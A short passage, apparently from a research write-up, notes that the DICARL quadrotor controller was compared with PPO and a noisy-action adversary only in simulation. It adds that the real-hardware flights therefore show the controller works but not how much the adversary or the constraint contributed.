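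The simulation tests also compared DICARL with plain PPO and a noisy-action adversary, but neither of these baselines flew on the real quadrotor. The flights therefore show that the trained controller works on hardware, but not how much the adversary or the constraint contributed.
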